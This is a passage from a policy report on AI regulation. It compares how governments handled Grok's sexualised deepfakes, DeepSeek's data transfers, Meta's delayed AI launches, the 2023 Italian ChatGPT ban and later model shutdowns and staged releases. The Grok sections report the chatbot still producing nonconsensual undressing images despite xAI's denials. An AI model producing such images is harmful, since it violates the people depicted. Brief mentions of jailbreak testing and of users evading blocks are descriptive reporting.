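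Two points favour the governments. Grok may have refused more often in Southeast Asia, where local restrictions could have applied, and the reporters did not test it there. The governments had also been worried about the public distribution of these images, and Reuters confirmed that the @grok account was no longer producing them in such large numbers. A government concerned mainly about strangers publicly posting fake undressed images of its citizens could reasonably think the situation had improved a lot.

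But officials could not learn from a promise which channels still failed, or how often. Reuters needed nine people and 98 prompts to get a rough answer for the United States and Britain. A government could have run the same test cheaply from Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur before lifting its order.

### The Dutch ruling

Offlimits, the Dutch centre that sued over Grok, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, after Offlimits had gone to court, and "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without consent. Offlimits met them on 9 March and, the same day, used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. According to Offlimits, such results were easy to get with both free and paid accounts.

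The lawyers said they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and the Grok tab in X had refused them. The prompts may have worked only some of the time or only on another channel, or xAI may have blocked them since. The lawyers had not tried prompts involving children, because this is illegal, so they could not show that the filters for children worked. The judge pointed out that their list of protected channels seemed to leave out the standalone app. The judge also said it was inconsistent to call such images impossible while arguing that no one could guarantee full compliance.

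The court ruled on 26 March, 35 days after Offlimits' application. It rejected the argument that responsibility lay with users, because xAI controls what Grok can do. Each defendant had ten working days from receiving the judgment to explain in writing how it had complied, according to Jahangir. The judgment went further than a promise to improve, because a company that fails to comply owes a daily penalty. The judge added that the companies would have nothing to pay if the images were impossible to make, as they said. It is unclear whether xAI has paid any penalties.

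Later reviews found that the problem continued, though they did not test specifically whether Grok protects Dutch residents. In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexualised images of real women posted to X over the previous month. This figure cannot be compared directly with the millions estimated for January, because NBC did not attempt a full count.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) analysed public creations from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and found sexual videos of celebrities among them. The system also still allowed full nudity. xAI removed the items WIRED had found, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing reported items helps the people shown in them but does not stop users from making more.

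### The slower investigations

Britain's investigation has not produced a finding. In February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the law limits Ofcom's ability to investigate images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom can examine how X handles the spread of these images, but the retests found the most explicit ones on Grok's own website and app.

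Ofcom did plan a proper test. Digital Policy Alert records that it announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. As of the October update to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had published no conclusion about Grok.

The investigation did produce one quick fix, for a problem unrelated to the Grok reports. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that should have been age-gated. It told X, which immediately changed the system. Ofcom then put aside the child-protection part of the case and concentrated on illegal content. X may have acted quickly because the investigation could still end in a fine, but it did so without a block, and Ofcom could tell it exactly what was wrong.

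When the European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, an official said that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that its outcome would show whether the EU can enforce its platform law at all. The law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

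Vergnolle also cites Washington Post reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had very few people to find the gaps that outsiders kept finding. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week the article appeared, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the old ones.

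It is also uncertain whether Indonesia ever carried out its threat to suspend Grok again. Neither Jahangir's March account of the other cases against Grok nor Vergnolle's December article mentions a new block in Southeast Asia, but both are mainly about Europe. Continuing reports of abuse gave the ministry reason to re-examine Grok, and it could have imposed a new network block quickly if officials were still testing Grok and found violations.

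## Whether companies leave, delay or comply: DeepSeek and Meta

xAI made promises to all three Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok. Other companies have been less accommodating. The Chinese company DeepSeek denied that Italy's Garante had any authority over it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, kept its AI assistant out of the European Union for nine months after an Irish regulator questioned its training plans. Each company also faced a second regulator over similar issues and reacted differently there.

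### DeepSeek in Italy

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, why and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The Record reports that the Garante also asked about web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and about how DeepSeek informed its users.

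The companies replied within two days, denying that European law applied to them. The GDPR can cover a company with no office in the EU if it offers a service to people there. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a statement of 30 January, calls the companies' answer "entirely unsatisfactory". The same day, the authority ordered both companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

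The Garante gave OpenAI nine conditions in 2023, but its statement on DeepSeek contained none. In *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio describes the limit on DeepSeek as definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT was temporary. DeepSeek therefore had no obvious way to get the limit lifted except to accept the Garante's jurisdiction and answer its questions. It is unclear whether the Garante has since relaxed the order, or whether its investigation changed how DeepSeek handles data.

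### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had been monitoring DeepSeek since its launch and found that the app sent data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that DeepSeek's privacy policy did not meet Korean law. According to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, the commission expected the fixes to take considerable time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 pm on 15 February 2025.

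Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* classes the Korean measure as an order. But the official who briefed reporters two days later called it a recommendation, and said the commission knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily. On the official's account, the measure falls just outside the definition of a sudden enforcement action, although DeepSeek could expect an order if it refused.

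South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek was mild. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores, but The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025) reports that the website stayed open. The data protection agency advised existing users not to enter personal information. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected some Korean rules, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the company had recently appointed a representative in the country.

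The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent user information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent when it launched in January, according to Reuters' *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (2025). DeepSeek told the commission that on 10 April it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped, and DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

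Ending the transfers went beyond changing documents, because it directly addressed one of the harms the commission had named. However, the April findings describe DeepSeek's conduct at launch, and the evidence that the transfers ended comes mainly from DeepSeek. An outsider can monitor what the app sends from a phone, but not what DeepSeek's servers later pass to another company. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek said it kept user data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", which a Korean inspector cannot easily examine.

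DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy. The regulators' demands seem to explain this better than market size, since Italy has about 59 million people and South Korea about 52 million. The Korean commission wanted DeepSeek to stop certain transfers and rewrite its policy, and let the website keep running in the meantime. The Garante questioned the legal basis for collecting the data at all. To answer the Garante on the merits, DeepSeek would have had to accept that the GDPR applied to it, which would have had consequences in every EU country, whereas its concessions to the Korean commission affected only South Korea.

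DeepSeek's representative in Korea may have helped by giving officials somebody to negotiate with. But DeepSeek may have appointed one because it already wanted to stay in the market. With only one company and two countries to compare, there is no way to tell which difference mattered most.

### Meta in Brazil

On 26 June 2024 a new privacy policy allowed Meta to train AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its platforms. Six days later Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop immediately. The order carried a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

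The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains the ANPD's reasons. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, as OpenAI does in Europe. The ANPD thought that people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. Posts can also reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law doesn't accept legitimate interest as a basis for using such sensitive data. Meta had also not explained how the training, which might include children's data, served children's best interests.

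The ANPD also objected that Meta treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. Meta had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only in its online privacy centre. Brazilians needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form. *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, by Meta's Fratta (2024), says Europeans needed three clicks.

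Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused, because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or showing that any were in effect. But it gave Meta five more working days to certify that the training had stopped, accepting that it was "technically unfeasible" to confirm this within the original five.

Later that month Meta switched off generative AI tools that were already live in Brazil, although the ANPD had ordered it only to stop training on Brazilians' data, not to remove products. According to Verdict, Meta said it was suspending the tools while it dealt with the authority's questions. Verdict describes the tools as Meta's AI assistant, but they were probably smaller features, because Meta (2024) says the assistant first reached Latin America on 23 July. The assistant gained Portuguese that day and launched in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico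 and Peru, but not in Brazil.

Meta may have worried that the tools would cause it more legal trouble, or it may have wanted Brazilian officials to see what the country stood to lose. Its statement fits both explanations.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, and to offer users and non-users an easier way to refuse. It also promised to pseudonymise the data by replacing details that directly identify people, and to guard against attempts to re-identify them. The ban on training with minors' data stayed in force.

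Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reports that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September. Meta launched the assistant in Brazil on 9 October, 78 days after launching it in the neighbouring countries and six days after the earliest 30-day notice period ended.

Brazilians gained a real choice they had barely had before. But Meta already offered much of the package in Europe, including the notices, the shorter form and the exclusion of minors. Copying it to Brazil presumably took little work, which may be why the dispute ended within two months.

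The ANPD approved a plan but did not publish a test of its results. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it remained unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the order and, if it had, what would happen to that data. The decision also did not explain how Meta would exclude minors. According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta promised not to use data from minors' accounts. That would not by itself exclude photos of children posted by adults, or posts by children who had given a false age.

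### Meta in Europe

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on public posts by European adults. From 22 May it sent people in Europe more than two billion emails and app notifications about the plan. The DPC raised concerns and, on behalf of the other European authorities, asked Meta to delay. Meta paused the plan on 14 June, although the DPC had issued no binding order. The DPC welcomed this as Meta's decision after "intensive engagement" (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024).

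Meta again did more than the regulator had asked, by also holding back its assistant, Meta AI. ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reports that Ireland's DPC had stopped the release, but the DPC's request covered only training. Meta's Fratta said at the time that without local information the company could offer only a "second-rate experience", so it could not launch the assistant in Europe for now.

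Meta's later conduct weakens that explanation. On 23 July 2024 it added French, German, Italian and Spanish to the assistant for users in other parts of the world, so it could already serve many Europeans in their own languages. When the assistant reached the EU in March 2025, Meta still had not trained it on EU users' posts. Meta may have been right that an assistant without that training would know less about local culture, but it evidently could have launched one earlier and chose to wait.

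Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a launch in 41 European countries and 21 overseas territories, in six languages. This came about nine months after the DPC's June 2024 request about the use of public posts as training material. The assistant had been available in the United States since 2023. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* describes the European version as text-only, so users could not create or edit images or ask questions about a picture. Meta blamed the European regulatory environment for these limits. The DPC's request concerned training data, so it does not by itself explain the missing image tools.

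Meta spokesperson Ellie Heatrick attributed the limited launch to "almost a year of intensive engagement" with regulators, according to The Hans India's *Meta AI Expands to Europe with Limited Features*.

Training on Europeans' posts began later still. The DPC had asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, for an opinion on AI training, and received it in December 2024. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) states that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC, however, describes it as general criteria for regulators to apply. The DPC also recommended further changes after Meta had revised its plans in response to the opinion, so it apparently did not consider the original approach good enough.

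The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed before the planned start of training on 27 May 2025, almost a year after the pause. Meta gave people longer notice and made the objection form easier to use and usable inside the apps. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering training data and the model's answers, and rewrote its risk assessments.

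These are improvements, but Meta would still train on adults' public posts unless they objected, as it had planned in 2024. Meta had already offered a form and notices that year, so the delay mostly refined them and gave people about a year longer to object. It is harder to tell whether the filters keep personal information out of the model's answers. The DPC required Meta to evaluate its own safeguards in a report due in October 2025, but a self-evaluation is weaker evidence than a test by the regulator or an outside laboratory.

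On the day of the Irish announcement, the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirmed that Meta had also agreed to the British privacy regulator's request to pause and review its plans. Meta launched the assistant in Britain on 9 October 2024, four months later and more than five months before the EU launch. The EU is by far the larger market, but Meta had to satisfy many national authorities there instead of one, and the DPC was waiting for the Board's opinion.

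Meta has since brought a newer product to the EU much faster. Muse, an agent that can carry out tasks in users' connected accounts, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, three months after the American one. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reports that a separate setting lets users choose whether their conversations help to improve Meta's models.

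The shorter wait suggests that the first delay did not lead Meta to pull back from Europe for long. Meta may have learned from the earlier dispute what European regulators would accept. Competitors were also selling similar agents by 2026, which gave Meta a reason to hurry.

### X's agreement in Ireland

In August 2024 the DPC took X to the Irish High Court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September, when X made the commitment permanent. The agreement restricted only training, and X kept Grok available in Europe.

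X and Meta faced the same regulator in the same summer over similar data. X gave up some of the data and kept its chatbot running, while Meta gave up the data for a time and also withheld its assistant. Stopping the training did not require either company to withdraw a product.

### What predicts withdrawal

The table shows only what users lost, not the years each company spent on ordinary negotiations. Only the Italian and Brazilian measures were clearly binding orders.

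| Case | Demand | What users lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Stop processing Italian users' data | Lawful access to the service | No fixed term |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Suspend the service and fix privacy faults | New downloads of the app | 72 days |
| Meta, Brazil | Stop training on users' data | Some live AI tools; the assistant came late | Assistant 78 days behind neighbouring countries |
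| Meta, Britain | Pause training on users' data | The assistant | About 4 months after the request |
| Meta, EU | Pause training on users' data | The assistant, then its image tools | About 9 months for text; longer for images |
| X, EU | Stop training on some posts | No loss of Grok | None |

Market size is a poor predictor of how quickly a company returns. Meta returned to Britain and Brazil on the same day, though Brazil has about three times as many people, and it made the much larger EU wait longest. Meta had switched off its tools in Brazil even though it was a very important market. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 102 million active Facebook users there, and Cyprus Mail (2024) reports that only India has more WhatsApp users.

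Market size may matter more to whether a company returns at all. Meta eventually returned to all three places, but none of them is small, so its record doesn't show what it would have done in a country of five million people. DeepSeek responded in opposite ways in its two markets, which were about the same size. These comparisons involve only two companies.

The difficulty of complying fits the cases better as an explanation. In Brazil, Meta could reuse notices and forms it had built for Europe, and the order ended in 59 days. DeepSeek could end a data transfer and revise a policy without rebuilding its model. OpenAI's return to Italy within about a month in 2023 also depended mostly on notices and forms. In the EU, by contrast, Meta did not know what it would have to do until regulators agreed on criteria, which took six months.

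Three quick returns and one slow one support this inference, but none of the companies published what compliance cost. The cost also depends partly on what regulators accept. The Garante let OpenAI return with its accuracy problem largely unsolved, and a stricter authority could have made compliance more expensive in the same case.

A company may find it easier to withdraw a small feature than to fix it. Meta launched an image tool on 7 July 2026 that drew on people's public content, and announced three days later that it was discontinuing the feature after criticism from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Meta also held back its assistant in Europe before anyone there was using it, which angered fewer people than switching off a popular chatbot would have.

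Local staff and assets seem to affect whether a company accepts a regulator's authority more than whether it keeps every product available. Meta must deal with the Irish regulator, the DPC, and has a large research laboratory in Paris, opened in 2015 (Euronews, 2024). It negotiated with the DPC without disputing its jurisdiction, but still withheld the assistant. DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where it had a representative, but refused in Italy, where it said it had no operations. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it cooperated with the Garante when its Irish subsidiary was only days old. The evidence that companies without a local presence will refuse therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek's response in Italy.

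Whether a demand concerns a filter or the training data predicts how a company responds less well than one might expect. Changing a filter alters the running product, and xAI and Anthropic both did so to get their services restored. A demand to stop future training is in some ways easier to meet because the company can leave the product alone, as X did with Grok. Meta withheld products after all three of its training disputes, but because these delays all came from one company, they may reflect its strategy more than anything about training data.

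Making a company remove what a finished model has already learned from people's data would be much more expensive, since it could mean training a replacement. The ANPD left open what should happen to any Brazilian data Meta had already used, and the Garante let ChatGPT return without requiring OpenAI to retrain its models. These disputes therefore give almost no evidence of how a company would respond if a regulator required retraining before a service could return.

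## What users do when a service is cut off

When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the Garante's privacy order, people in neighbouring countries could still use it. Economists have used this difference in access to estimate what the chatbot was worth to Italian programmers and investors. ChatGPT was then four months old and often wrong, so their results may not hold for the AI services of 2026.

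The better studies use difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of the block by subtracting the change in similar countries from the change in Italy over the same days after the block. This assumes that Italy would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other countries.

### Programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated the block's effects in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published while the block was still in force. They collected the public activity of about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a version of a program for others to install. The gap disappeared over the next three working days.

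The halving was a small change in absolute terms because releases are rare. About 2.4% of these users published one on a given day, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not fall measurably, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the most likely cause was the time people spent looking for ways round the block.

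Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Across all users, they found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of the code people produced, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

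The overall result combines different effects on newer and older users. People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain peaked two days into the block and then shrank. Longer-standing users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, although that decrease is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The improvement in the quality of newer users' work remains clearly significant after the same correction.

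Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code with mistakes they could not spot. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They could not rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction. Their measure of skill, the age of a GitHub account, is rough because an experienced programmer may have joined late.

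Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite for beginners. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, covering Italy's entire ChatGPT block and the four weeks after it. Italian users' productivity, measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the quarter with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant fall.

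Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short to see how losing ChatGPT affects software work. This can't fully explain why their results differ from Kreitmeir and Raschky's, because they estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect over almost the same days. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently. Until somebody runs both methods on the same data, the evidence supports only a range for the average programmer, from no loss of output to a loss of several percent. It is also unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

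### Analysts and investors

Peer-reviewed evidence from finance suggests more clearly that losing access did harm. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, which is a good comparison because news about a company reaches both groups. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that the analysts in Italy relied less on AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means some investors know much less than others.

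In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied 177 analysts, about a third of them probably based in Italy. The Italian group's likelihood of issuing any forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group's.

The working paper by Bertomeu and colleagues also estimates that Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their value during the ban, relative to matched companies elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. This much larger figure, which comes from a sample of 228 listed Italian companies, needs more caution. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

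Work lost during four weeks without ChatGPT can hardly explain a 9% fall in these companies' value, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. The exposed shares also did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in the long-term prospects of such companies in Italy because privacy rules were uncertain. If so, investors were reacting mostly to the possibility of further regulatory orders. The exposed group covered only two broad sectors, so bad news specific to those sectors in Italy could also have contributed. There was no similar fall after an earlier shock, when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022.

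### How quickly the blocks leaked

OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian IP addresses, so people in Italy could get around the block with a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared interest in VPNs in Italy and other EU countries. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, the relative volume of Google searches about VPNs rose by about 52 percentage points more than their model predicted for Italy without a block. The effect faded over the next three days.

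Tor is a network that hides where its users are. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise, was about 9% higher over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

Search data show that people looked for ways around the block. Those searches faded quickly, which could mean either that most people succeeded or that they gave up. Kreitmeir and Raschky, like Bertomeu and colleagues, point out that many employers forbid VPNs on office networks. An analyst at a bank may therefore have lost ChatGPT for the whole month, while a freelance programmer may have lost it for an afternoon.

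If many of the Italians in the productivity studies evaded the block and kept using ChatGPT, the studies underestimate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues tried to address this by re-running their analysis on the first week alone, when they assumed few people would have had a VPN. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day.

A weaker study, Kikuchi's *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024), used daily counts from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, whose volunteers run software that tests whether networks block or tamper with traffic. The count of one type of result in Italy, "HTTP Invalid Requests", was lower between 27 March and 11 April 2023. Kikuchi treats these as the dates of the ban and concludes that the ban left users unable to reach services.

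The dip doesn't match the dates of the block, since it began four days before OpenAI blocked Italy and ended 17 days before access returned. Kikuchi also had no comparison country, and the counts can fall because fewer volunteers run the test. To explain the pattern, the study uses a statistical model that sorts days into hidden "states", each with its own average count. The model comparison favours six states, but the conclusion refers to seven. The study shows that one count dipped in Italy that spring, but it can't show how many people lost ChatGPT or got round the block, especially since OpenAI was refusing the visitors itself and Italian networks had no need to interfere.

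The blocks of Grok in January 2026 were incomplete even for users who made no effort to get around them. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) describes how a reporter for a Malaysian outlet tried the service a day after the order. Internet providers had blocked Grok's own website and app, but Grok still answered inside X, both in the mobile app and in a browser. TRP attributed this to a VPN or foreign DNS servers, partly based on Grok's own replies.

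A simpler explanation is that Malaysia had not blocked X, and Grok is built into it. The same thing happened in Indonesia. Nusantara Notes' *Grok blocked* (2026) reports that Grok still worked within X for its writer two days after the government restricted Grok. These are two people's experiences, but they fit the way the blocks worked.

The blocks covered the website and the app, but the governments depended on xAI's own restrictions for public images on X, the images Indonesians and Malaysians were most likely to see.

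Users could not get around the Fable 5 shutdown with a VPN, because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, ran a script that kept sending requests to the model on the evening of the US order. The model stopped responding at 9:59 pm Washington time.

Users start getting around a country-level block within a day or so, and sooner if the service is also built into a product that stays online. Only the developer can shut off a hosted model completely, and even then its customers can switch to a different model.

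### Where Fable 5's customers went

The most detailed figures on how users respond to a cutoff come from OpenRouter, a gateway that developers use to send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on the site yage.ai, reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same period, GLM-5.2, a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

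The post's daily figures make that doubtful. Traffic to the previous GLM model was below its usual level on each of the three days after Fable 5 went offline. It jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Developers seem to have moved because a cheap new model had arrived, and might have tried it even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

Anthropic's loss also looks smaller against the week before the launch, when its share was 19.1%. OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about a third during June, so Anthropic was handling over 20% more OpenRouter traffic at the end of the month than before Fable 5 launched. Many customers probably went back to Opus 4.8 or other Claude models, which had all stayed available, but the figures do not track individual customers. OpenRouter is also only one gateway, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or through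 a cloud provider.

Business spending data suggest that the order set Anthropic back only briefly. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a press article reposted on the Link mailing list, reports that the order hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June and that growth then rebounded. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on card transactions at the payment company Slash, found that Anthropic "retook the lead" from OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. Ramp, another payment company, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that 43.5% of the US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June.

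Fable 5 never became most customers' main model. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that it made up 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic two months after its release, and that its share had stopped growing. Opus 4.8's share was 28% in July, according to figures Willison reproduced. Price probably explains this better than the order does, since Fable 5 was expensive and businesses were trying to control their AI spending.

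### Dependence and the cost of a shutdown

The US order came three days after Fable 5's release, so hardly anyone could have built much around the model. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected the direct loss to be limited for this reason. Customers could also return to the models they had used the week before. An order that took every Claude model offline would be far more disruptive.

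A cutoff would also affect many more companies than it would have a year earlier. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) put the share of businesses paying Anthropic at 11.1% in July 2025, about a quarter of the 2026 figure. A paying business may not depend on the service, but one that uses a model every day in its software or customer service has to find and test a replacement before it can carry on as before.

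The Italian ban offers some direct evidence that heavier users lose more. Bertomeu and colleagues found larger effects among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted. The studies of programmers are less helpful because their results for beginners conflict and nobody recorded how much each programmer had used ChatGPT.

Customers in 2026 have more alternatives than Italians had in 2023, and a gateway such as OpenRouter makes switching fairly easy. This makes losing any one model less disruptive, though it helps less if a company has spent many months adapting its prompts and tests to that model. An order that cuts off a model is therefore likely to disrupt users much less in the model's first week than a year later.

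## Whether other laboratories change course: US releases after June 2026

Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department suggested to Congress in July 2026 that the order against Anthropic would make other developers more cooperative. OpenAI and Google are the obvious companies to check, because both released frontier models in the following months and neither is known to have received a similar letter. But the US government was already testing companies' models and preparing to test more before it acted against Anthropic, so some of the later cooperation would have happened anyway.

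### Testing before 12 June

On 5 May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced expanded agreements with AI developers. According to NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISI, developers often hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can assess dangerous abilities thoroughly. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing.

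President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those found and decide which repairs to distribute first.

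Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials.

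Under the order's wording, the 30 days of government access come before even the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as coming before the public launch. The order therefore already implied a staged release, in which a small approved group gets a new model before the public.

All of this was voluntary, and the order ruled out using the framework to create mandatory licensing or pre-approval. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the arrangements could still "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

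### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Sol was the most capable, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. OpenAI at first offered them only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, puts the number at roughly 20 and notes that OpenAI had not named them. The day before the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo that The Information reported and KEYT quoted.

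OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step towards a wide release within weeks, and said it would meanwhile help the administration develop the framework and a repeatable process for later models.

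Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview, once the administration had approved it. CAISI had carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. If the administration did approve the release, it went well beyond the executive order, which invited companies to choose early customers together with officials but gave officials no say over when companies released a model to the public.

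It is hard to tell whether the evaluation made GPT-5.6 safer. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, but Quartz did not report any safeguard that changed as a result. OpenAI had put much of the protection in place before the preview began. It had used over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and had built classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

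OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn where the safeguards blocked legitimate work, so any adjustments in those 13 days may have loosened the safeguards in some places and tightened them in others. The evaluation delayed the general release, but showing that it improved safety would require jailbreak success rates from before and after.

### Who chose the early customers

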